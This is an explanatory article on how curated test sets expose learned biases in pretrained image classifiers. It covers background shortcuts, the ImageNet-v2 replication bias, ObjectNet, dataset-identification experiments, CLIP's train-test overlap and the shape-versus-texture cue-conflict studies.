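# Testing pretrained image models for learned biases with newly curated datasets

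## How a new dataset can test what a pretrained model has learned

An image classifier is a program that names the thing shown in a photograph. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of example photographs. For years the standard collection was ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its common version, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. ImageNet's builders searched for each class name and its synonyms, in several languages, on image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the class. The labels are accurate, with only five errors found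 in a manual check of 1,500 test images.

A network that has already been trained this way is called a pretrained model, and people often want to use it for something other than recognizing the classes it was trained on. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, describe a typical case. A researcher has too few animal photographs to train an accurate network from scratch, so she downloads a pretrained model and adapts it, which is called transfer learning. The data used to train the downloaded model is the source dataset, and the researcher's own photographs are the target dataset. Transfer learning usually improves accuracy. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 target datasets and found that starting from ImageNet weights beat starting from random weights in 189 of 192 combinations,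 though on a dataset of car models their best network gained only 0.6 percentage points (93.3% against 92.7%).

A cue is any property of an image that could inform a network's answer, such as an object's shape, texture or colour, or the background behind it. A learned bias is a systematic reliance, acquired in training, on a cue that should not decide the answer or should count for less. Judging objects by texture more than by shape is a well-known example. People decide which cues should count. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests and fails elsewhere, and they grant that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Background, for instance, is real evidence, because an animal in a desert is more likely to be a camel than a cow. Relying on it becomes a problem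 when it overrides the evidence from the animal itself.

### Why held-out photographs cannot expose a bias

The usual way to check a classifier is to set some labelled photographs aside before training and count how many the trained network gets right. These held-out photographs come from the same source as the training images. For ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the validation and test images with the same search-and-vote procedure used for the training images, and split them at random. Any bias in how people photograph an object and post it online therefore appears in both the training and test images, and a network can exploit it without losing accuracy on the test.

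In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More pictures with the same layout, however many, could not have distinguished these rules.

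The standard example with real photographs uses cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a training set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Suppose there are 500 photographs of each animal, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 475 of each animal right, or 95%. A classifier that looks only at the animal and misjudges one in twenty also gets 95%, so the two have the same held-out score.

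A new dataset separates the two classifiers. If every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, the background classifier scores 0%, while the animal classifier still scores 95%. If the researcher instead edits the held-out photographs to give each animal the opposite background, the 5% that began in unusual places end up in the usual ones, and the background classifier scores 5%. In general, its score equals the share of test photographs with the usual background, so an even mix would give 50%, the same as random guessing.

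Arjovsky and colleagues partly blame the routine practice of randomly shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets. If photographs from one country show cows on grass 80% of the time and photographs from another show it 90% of the time, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the two sets removes this evidence.

The well-known cow example rests on only three photographs of cows, which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran through a commercial tagging service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an Alpine pasture, but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for either of two seaside scenes. These results illustrate the problem, but three photographs cannot establish how common it is.

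### Why a drop in accuracy proves little by itself

Real networks rarely score 95% on one set and 0% on the other. Scores in between are harder to interpret, because new photographs lower accuracy for many reasons besides the one under test, such as different cameras, lighting, or framing. All such differences between training data and test data are called dataset shift.

Take a model that scores 92% on held-out images. A researcher assembles a curated test set, cows on sand and camels on grass, and the model scores 60%. It is tempting to charge all 32 lost points to the background. But suppose the researcher also assembles a matched control set, with the same cameras, the same selection of animals and the same labelling, except that the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The model scores 66% on that. The loss then splits in two:

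92 − 60 = (92 − 66) + (66 − 60) = 26 + 6

Dataset shift accounts for 26 points of the drop and the swap for 6. The model may well have a background bias, but a much smaller one than the raw drop suggested.

This subtraction isolates the effect of the background only if the control images match the swapped images in other respects. If the researcher makes the swapped images by cutting out animals and pasting them onto new scenery, the control images need the same editing, but with ordinary scenery. Otherwise, the effect of visible editing traces is counted as an effect of the background. Differences in percentage points are also hard to compare because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, one extra point means something different at 50% accuracy than at 99%. They compare the odds of a correct answer instead. Here the odds fall from 11.5 to 1.9 to 1.5, and the swap accounts for about an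 eighth of the loss on a logarithmic scale, compared with nearly a fifth in percentage points.

ObjectNet shows how hard it is to attribute a drop in accuracy to a single cause. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the room, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. They kept 50,000 images, to be used only for testing. ImageNet models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet. The team attributed the drop to the varied rooms, rotations and viewpoints, which meant that models could no longer rely on regularities such as chairs standing upright in typical rooms. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, whereas many ObjectNet scenes contain several. He drew a box around each target object and ran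 the models on the box alone. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than the original figures, and 20 to 30 points higher when he ran both the full and cropped images with his own code. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap to ImageNet remained, and the improvement can't be attributed only to removing other objects, because cropping also removes background and makes the target larger in the frame.

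Barbu and colleagues had better evidence than the raw drop in accuracy. They compared photographs within their own set and reported a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms. But this gap is weak evidence of a background bias, because they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. With roughly 40 photographs per class and room, and accuracy near 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of something like 12 to 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms.

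The main experiment by Beery and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of location. They took an ImageNet-pretrained network, trained it further on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras, and tested it on the same cameras and on nine new ones in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. They also checked whether a different mix of species at the new locations could explain the gap, and found the mixes similar. When they trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, error still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones. Cropping reduced the gap from 22 points to 11, so scenery outside the crop probably explains a good part of the original gap. The rest could come from scenery left inside the crop, or from differences in flash, angle and distance.

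### Four ways to use the pretrained model

Experiments differ in which of two parts of the pretrained network they keep. All the layers but the last turn an image *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), its features. The last layer multiplies these by a table of weights *W* to get a score for each class, so the output is *W*φ(*x*).

In direct evaluation, the researcher runs the model on new images without further training to test whether it relies on a particular cue. Any bias that appears was therefore already in the model. However, the test images must belong to classes the model was trained to recognize, which limited ObjectNet to 113 of its 313 classes.

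Fixed-feature transfer keeps φ and trains a new *W* on the target dataset, which tests whether the pretrained features carry a bias into a new task. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, a widely used ImageNet network, on ObjectNet photographs of classes it already knew. (They call this fine-tuning, a term other authors reserve for retraining the whole network.) Training on eight photographs per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 per class raised it only to 50%. They took the slow rise as a sign that the difficulty lay in ObjectNet's controls and not in some quirk of the images. Accuracy would also rise slowly if the frozen features lacked information needed to classify the new photographs, because a new last layer can only reweight what φ provides.

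Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it could remove a bias learned in pretraining, but Salman and colleagues found that some biases survive it. It is also the case closest to practice, since it beat fixed features in 179 of 192 combinations in the comparison by Kornblith and colleagues. But an adapted model has learned from two datasets and could have picked up the bias from either. To tell which, the researcher needs a second model with the same architecture, trained from scratch on the target dataset alone. If only the adapted model shows the bias, it probably came from pretraining.

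Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) left that comparison out of *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*. They fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained networks on eight collections of farm and plant photographs, then tested them on small patches that showed mostly background. On six of the eight collections, the networks named the right class more often than chance. The networks can hardly have learned to link a particular soil with a particular weed from ImageNet, so the result probably reflects associations they learned from the farm photographs.

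Like fixed-feature transfer, a linear probe keeps φ fixed and trains a linear classifier on top. Salman and colleagues note that retraining the last layer amounts to exactly this, so the computation can be identical, but the purpose is different. The prober chooses a label of scientific interest, such as grass or sand, to test whether the features encode it. A successful probe shows that the features contain this information, but not that the original *W* gives it any weight. A network could encode the background accurately and still classify by the animal.

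### What confirms a bias, what refutes it, and what settles nothing

To test a suspected bias, a researcher must first state what it predicts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats expected behaviour as a contract and describes three kinds of test that can show a breach. A researcher can sort an existing test set by some property and compare the groups, such as photographs of cows on grass and on sand. A researcher can also collect a new set that differs from the training data in a stated way, or alter individual images and compare the model's answers before and after. With altered images, each cow serves as its own control, so differences between cows don't affect the comparison.

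The background hypothesis is supported only if accuracy falls from the control set to the swapped set by more than sampling error. The wrong answers should also be classes associated with the background shown. If a model with 1,000 classes labels a cow on sand "camel", that is much stronger evidence than if it had answered "sofa". In a two-class test, every wrong answer is the other animal, so the direction of the errors provides no further evidence.

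Above-chance accuracy on background patches can have explanations other than reliance on background, such as class imbalance. On DeepWeeds, a collection of Australian weed photographs with nine classes, the networks of Dalal and colleagues classified 51.7% of the background patches correctly, against a chance level of 11.1%. But a network that always answers with the most common class scores that class's share of the test set, even if it uses nothing in the image. When the team cut every class down to the same number of images, accuracy fell to about chance. On OpenSprayer, a two-class weed collection, the networks stayed above chance after the same correction, which is much better evidence that they relied on background.

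The choice of test images can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues want a good test to have a clear shift and a well-defined right answer, and to be hard for most current models. The last condition makes sense for a benchmark meant to drive progress, but it is risky in a test for one particular bias, because accuracy will drop on images picked for being hard whether or not that bias is the cause.

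A bias confirmed in one network may not appear in others, even if they were trained the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that were identical except for the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes their starting weights. The networks performed similarly on held-out data but differently on tests like these. A claim about ImageNet models in general therefore requires testing several networks.

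Even if accuracy doesn't drop on the swapped set, a researcher who wants to refute the suspected bias has to name the smallest drop that would matter and show that the test would have detected it. Suppose a ten-point drop would matter, and accuracy on the control and swapped sets differs by one point, with a margin of error of three points either way. This result rules out a ten-point drop for this model and this kind of image.

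Most null results are harder to interpret, often because there are too few images. With 100 photographs in each set, the standard error on the difference between 66% and 60% is about seven points, so a real six-point effect would usually go undetected. With 2,000 in each set, it is about 1.5 points, so the same effect would be clear. A null result is also hard to interpret when the model already does badly on the control set, since it has little accuracy left to lose. And sometimes the images do not present the cue properly. On PlantDoc, a set of plant disease photographs in 27 classes, the networks of Dalal and colleagues scored 3.7% on background patches, which is exactly chance. The networks may have ignored the background, but they scored only 44% on whole photographs, and each patch was 20 pixels square, stretched to more than ten times its width. A patch that small would not show rows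 of crops or a line of trees, so a network that relied on them could still score at chance.

Researchers can check the test by trying it on a network that is certain to have the bias. They train the network on photographs with the animals cut out and the gaps filled in, so that it can learn only from the background, and then run it on the control and swapped sets. Its accuracy should fall sharply on the swapped set. If it does not, the test cannot be trusted to find the bias in other networks.

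## Rebuilt test sets: how far accuracy falls when no bias is being tested

Several teams have built new test sets for models trained on ImageNet, and the models can be less accurate on these unfamiliar photographs. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points even when the builders tried to match the original test set.

### Images, class frequencies and labelling rules

Accuracy can differ between two test sets because the images within each class look different, because the classes come in different proportions, or because annotators apply the labels differently.

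Class proportions are the easiest to correct for. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the class is. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of cows and 60% of camels right. It scores 84% on a test set with four cows for every camel and 66% on one with four camels for every cow, even though its accuracy on each class is the same. Weighting every class equally removes the difference.

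Changes in labelling rules are harder to spot because the photographs can stay the same. If one group of annotators accepts a cow-shaped milk jug as a "cow" and another rejects it, a model's score depends on which group labelled the test set.

Changes in the images cover everything else, including the background or other cue that a bias test alters on purpose.

### A copy of ImageNet's test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues wanted to know whether years of tuning models against the same test images had inflated their scores. They built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. They then mixed these candidates with some of ImageNet's original validation images, showed them to paid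 workers in grids of 48, and asked the workers to select the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, new or original, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. For each class, the team drew ten new images with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, and removed any mislabeled images by hand.

Models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt test set. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the most accurate model tested fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point either way, which is too small to explain the drop, so either the models had overfitted to the old test images or the new images were harder.

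The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy. If overfitting had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest history of results to tune against. Overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, as the team acknowledge, but harder images are the likelier explanation.

Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions from the same pool of candidate Flickr images. Workers selected the original validation images 71% of the time on average.

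| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions have correct labels, but average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. A researcher collecting photographs of cows on sand makes the same kind of choice when deciding which pictures are clear enough to keep, and that choice could easily affect accuracy more than the sand does.

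The first row of the table is puzzling. Workers selected those images slightly more often than the originals, so they should have been about as easy, but the models' accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

### How matching on noisy votes made the copy harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the step in which Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones. Each image has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it, which ten votes can estimate only roughly. ImageNet's images had already been filtered for quality, while the Flickr candidates were raw search results, many of them poor. If an image from each pool gets 7 votes out of 10, the ImageNet image is therefore more likely to be a good one that got too few votes by chance, and the Flickr image a worse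 one that got too many.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Beta distributions are a standard way to describe an uncertain proportion, and Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose the true frequencies follow Beta(8.5, 1.5) among ImageNet images and Beta(6, 4) among Flickr candidates, so the pools average 0.85 and 0.60. After *k* acceptances in *n* votes, Bayes' rule gives an expected true frequency of (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). For an image accepted by 7 workers out of 10, that is:

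ImageNet: (8.5 + 7)/(10 + 10) = 0.775

Flickr: (6 + 7)/(10 + 10) = 0.65

The two images have identical votes, but their expected true frequencies differ by 12.5 percentage points. If 28 of 40 workers accept each image, the expected frequencies are 0.73 and 0.68. The gap shrinks as the number of votes grows, but it never reaches zero.

Engstrom and colleagues calculate how this affects a whole test set, using a similar model in which the frequencies follow Beta(α + 1, β) for ImageNet and Beta(α, β) for Flickr. With *n* votes per image, the frequencies in the matched set are a mixture of the two distributions, and a share (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) comes from the unfiltered Flickr distribution. For α = β = 2 and ten votes per image, that share is 4/14, or 29%.

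Recht and colleagues could not have seen the problem in their averages of 0.73 and 0.71, because they computed the 0.73 from the same votes they had used to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Those ten flips make the chosen coins look rigged, and only new flips would show that they are fair.

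So the team collected new votes from 40 workers per image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-v2 images 80.7% of the time. The team then estimated how models would score on ImageNet-v2 if its images were weighted to match the originals' selection frequencies. Using the new votes directly cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes per image still give a noisy estimate of selection frequency, so some of the bias remained. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the bias by leaving out one vote at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

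The last figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but the general finding has independent support. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the original votes, using five per image instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was making the new set harder. Some of the remaining drop could come from a change in labelling rules. Workers had approved the original images twice, several years apart, but only the later group had approved the new ones. The team could not measure the effect of this difference.

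Anyone building a matched control set can make the same mistake. If the photographs of cows on grass come from a carefully filtered collection and those of cows on sand come from a raw web search, matching them on a few votes will leave the sand photographs harder. Collecting fresh votes after choosing the images would reveal the mismatch.

Matching on selection frequency can also make a test understate the bias it is meant to measure. Selection frequency predicts which images are hard for models, but not why they are hard. Recht and colleagues suggest that small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses may be reasons. If workers are also less likely to accept a photograph of a cow on a beach, then matching will discard many of the photographs in which the background matters most.

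### Measuring robustness relative to ordinary accuracy

Models that do well on the original ImageNet images also do well on the new ones, and the relationship is close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues fitted:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the original images should therefore score about 68.6% on ImageNet-v2. If it scores 72%, it is 3.4 points more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Borji describes a much larger 2020 comparison by Taori and colleagues, which covered 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They concluded that robustness measurements should control for ordinary accuracy, because a model can look more robust just because it is more accurate overall.

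The line underestimates Fisher vectors, a method Recht and colleagues tested that predates modern neural networks. The method scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones, while the line predicts 18.8%. This is probably because a straight line fits percentages badly over such a wide range, not because Fisher vectors are remarkably robust. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on the probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, a line drawn through AlexNet and the most accurate model predicts about 25% for Fisher vectors, close to the actual score.

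Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the points fall on a line. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill *s*. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Averaging over the images gives:

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit scale undoes Φ, so accuracy becomes a linear function of skill. On that scale, accuracy on one test set is also a linear function of accuracy on any other, whatever their average difficulty. In this model, a harder test set lowers every classifier's score in a regular way, even if no classifier has a particular bias. The team present the model as only one possible explanation.

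The same method can help test for bias. A network that depends less on background than the other networks should score above their line when animals appear on swapped backgrounds. But a network on the line may still be biased, because if all the networks rely on background to a similar degree, the line already includes the effect.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the matching problem also affected the slope of the line. For their set of models, the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09 after the correction. The way the test set was built may therefore explain why better models seemed to lose fewer points on new images.

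### ObjectNet, where the builders changed the images on purpose

Barbu and colleagues varied ObjectNet's photographs by telling each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object and which of three angles to photograph it from. A box on the phone's screen showed the required pose. Workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team discarded nearly half. Many of the rejected pictures were of a screen displaying the object, because the worker did not own one.

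The team tried to keep the test easy in other ways. The objects are mostly near the centre of the picture and rarely hidden. In a preliminary check, seven people named the objects with about 95% accuracy. Borji looked through the same dataset and thought many images were hard even for people, though he describes that part of his analysis as somewhat anecdotal.

Models lost 12 points on ImageNet-v2 and 40 to 45 on ObjectNet, but the difference can't simply be attributed to rooms, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-v2 is not a matched control for ObjectNet, which also has different photographers, cameras and homes. The datasets were also labelled differently. ImageNet's workers judged whether an existing picture showed a class, while ObjectNet's workers were given a class name and photographed an object that fitted it. In a photo of a cluttered kitchen, the correct answer is therefore the object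 the worker posed, even if a model predicts another object that is plainly visible. Borji's cropped images reduce this problem, but they recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Barbu and colleagues report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when they keep only the rooms, rotations and viewpoints on which models do best. Chance alone would produce some of this recovery, as it would some of the gap between their best and worst rooms.

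A better comparison would define the usual conditions in advance, such as an upright chair in a living room seen from the side. Photographs that meet those conditions would make a good control set for the unusual ones, since they come from the same kind of workers, phones and homes. ObjectNet records the room, rotation and viewpoint requested for every image, so the comparison needs no new photographs. Each class would have few usual images, but a researcher could pool results over the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet.

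### Teaching a classifier to tell datasets apart

Even large, varied collections of photographs differ in ways that people find hard to see. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) revived "Name That Dataset", a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier predicts which dataset an image came from. If the datasets were all random samples from the same population of images, no classifier could beat chance on images it had not seen.

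The 2011 version used 12 datasets and a simple classifier, which did well above chance. Liu and He used three much larger collections: YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the web. They trained a network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

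As a control, Liu and He randomly split YFCC into three artificial datasets. A network could memorize which set each image belonged to when there were few enough images, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. The real datasets must therefore differ systematically.

It is less clear which differences between datasets a network uses to tell them apart. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them, and accuracy stayed high. Even at 32 by 32 pixels it was 68.4%. They concluded that the network was using more than technical traces such as those left by file compression. They also trained a linear classifier to recognize ImageNet's classes from the frozen features of networks trained to tell datasets apart. It reached up to 34.8% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights, so the features carry some information about content.

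Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the accuracy comes from image size. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. Their best evidence comes from computer-generated textures with no recognizable content. When the textures were 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp, three networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp.

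Their other results are harder to interpret. Passing every image through a smaller intermediate size, to disrupt the traces, cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. But this step also removes real detail, and accuracy was still about twice chance. They also sorted the images into three clusters, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and found that the clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of images. They take this to mean that the datasets differ little in content. However, clustering picks out the most prominent groupings and could miss a consistent but less prominent difference in content. The clusters did reflect some differences, since the correctly grouped images showed mostly people and indoor scenes for CC, products and graphics for DataComp, and outdoor scenes for YFCC.

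Researchers could use the same experiment to check a matched control set. They could mask out the backgrounds in the control and swapped photographs, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart by the animals alone. If it beats chance on new images, something other than the background differs between the sets. The researchers would then know to investigate that difference, though it may not affect the model under test. For example, traces of resizing may not change whether a network recognizes a cow.

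### Models trained on web-scale data

The accuracy drops on ImageNet-v2 and ObjectNet come from ImageNet models published up to 2018, so they are a poor guide to how current models would score. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, which may include images similar to the test images even when ImageNet does not.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions and can classify images from class names alone. The versions they studied were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. CLIP does better than ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, but worse on ImageNet's own validation images. Higher accuracy on ImageNet itself therefore cannot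 explain CLIP's advantage on the drawings.

Near-copies in the training data might explain CLIP's accuracy on the drawings. The team found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 35% of the drawings correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

To test this explanation, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies account for part of CLIP's performance on these tests, but most of it must come from other properties of its training data.

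To test a model like this for bias, a researcher would need to search its training data for copies of the curated images, which is possible only if the developer has made the data public. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem when they released ObjectNet. They put a one-pixel red border around every photograph, to be removed just before testing, so that anyone can recognize a copy in a training set.

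## Images that set shape against texture

A test can avoid much of the trouble with falling accuracy by not scoring answers as right or wrong. If a picture has the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, a network that answers "cat" has relied on shape, and one that answers "elephant" has relied on texture. Psychologists call such a picture a cue conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of these pictures and showed them to networks and to people. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, was the standard kind of image classifier at the time.)

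### Why silhouettes and line drawings were not enough

The team also removed the texture from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds by turning them into black silhouettes and line drawings. ImageNet-trained networks did much worse on these than people did, as one would expect if the networks depended on texture. But ordinary dataset shift could also explain the low scores, because the networks had trained only on photographs, and a silhouette differs from a photograph in many ways besides its lack of texture.

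A conflict picture contains evidence for both the shape answer and the texture answer, and its statistics are closer to those of a photograph. It still looks odd, which may cause many mistakes. But if a network answers "oven" for the cat with elephant skin, the answer counts for neither cue. Such mistakes distort the comparison only if the process that makes the pictures damages one cue more than the other.

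### How the conflict experiment worked

The 160 object photographs cover 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle, clock and truck, with ten photographs each. Another 48 photographs show textures, three per category. For animals, these are mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured things, the team used photographs of many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might label an image "cat" only because it could not recognize elephant skin.

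The team combined the photographs by style transfer, in which an algorithm adjusts a picture's pixels until its layout matches one photograph and its fine patterns match another. They made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture categories were the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

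The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The team mapped the networks' 1,000 classes to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

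Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

A similar network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, also favoured texture, so the bias is not unique to networks trained on ImageNet. The team also made images without style transfer, by cutting object shapes out of texture photographs. People still went by shape on these images, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the measured bias depends partly on how the images are made.

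### The shape-bias score

The percentages above are shape-bias scores. If *S* is the share of all conflict pictures for which a network names the shape, and *T* the share for which it names the texture, then:

shape-bias score = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report *S* and *T* separately. Their own ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%:

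11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 11.7 / 60.1 = 19.5%

The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither and drop out of the score.

Because the score is a ratio, it can rise even when a network gets no better at recognizing shapes. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had learned only to detect how far a photograph was rotated, then trained a new ImageNet classifier on its frozen features. The resulting network scored 32.3%, against 21.9% for an ordinary network that they treated the same way. Nearly all of the difference came from naming the texture less often (29.8% of pictures against 48.2%), since it named the shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%). A program that guesses at random among the 16 categories names the shape and the texture equally often and so scores 50%, which is why a score near 50% means little without *S* and *T*.

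Small differences in the score also mean little. A network that names the shape or texture in 60.1% of 1,200 pictures gives about 720 usable answers. If the pictures were independent, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, but they reuse the same 160 objects and 48 textures, so the uncertainty is larger. The difference between the two teams' figures for ResNet-50, 22.1% and 19.5%, is well within the range expected from two training runs.

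The human score of 95.9% partly reflects textures that people can hardly recognize. Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shape and name the texture, and by Hermann and colleagues' count, that group was right on only 14.2% of pictures.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks favour texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Earlier results from BagNets supported this. These networks add up evidence from small patches, regardless of how the patches are arranged. A BagNet with patches only 9 pixels square had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

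The team built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The object's shape mostly survives, but its texture no longer helps to identify it. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one behind the conflict pictures, so that a network could not do well on those pictures just by learning one algorithm's quirks. After training on the repainted photographs, the BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored only 10.0% on them, which confirms that small patches were no longer enough. ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, and its shape-bias score on the conflict pictures rose from 22% to 81%.

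So the same architecture can learn either bias, depending on its training data. The team started these networks from ImageNet weights, so the extra training also overwrote a bias they already had. However, the team trained them for 60 passes through Stylized-ImageNet, which has as many images as ImageNet. A typical target dataset is far smaller, and the result doesn't show that fine-tuning on one would have the same effect.

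The paper's full title adds that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", but the evidence for this is mixed. In one set of tests, the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the ordinary one on almost all the distortions, including noise and low contrast, though not on blurring. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, it did no better overall, with an error score of 77.3 against 76.7 (lower is better). A network trained on both the original and repainted photographs scored 69.3. If shape bias itself protected networks from corruption, the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, with its 81% score, should have improved too. The network trained on both sets may have done better because its training data was more varied.

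### What produces the bias in ordinary training

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one, such as an H made of S's. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture, and since both are letters, neither is harder to identify in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50, trained to name one or the other, learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training for the large letter. A BagNet did worse on the large letters than on the small ones, as expected if no single patch is enough to identify the large letter.

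The cause therefore probably lies in how networks train on ImageNet. One possible cause was random cropping, a routine step that cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each training photograph and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat photograph may show plenty of fur but no outline. Training on the central part of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's score from 19.5% to 28.4%, AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%, and those of two other networks by about 5 points. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50.

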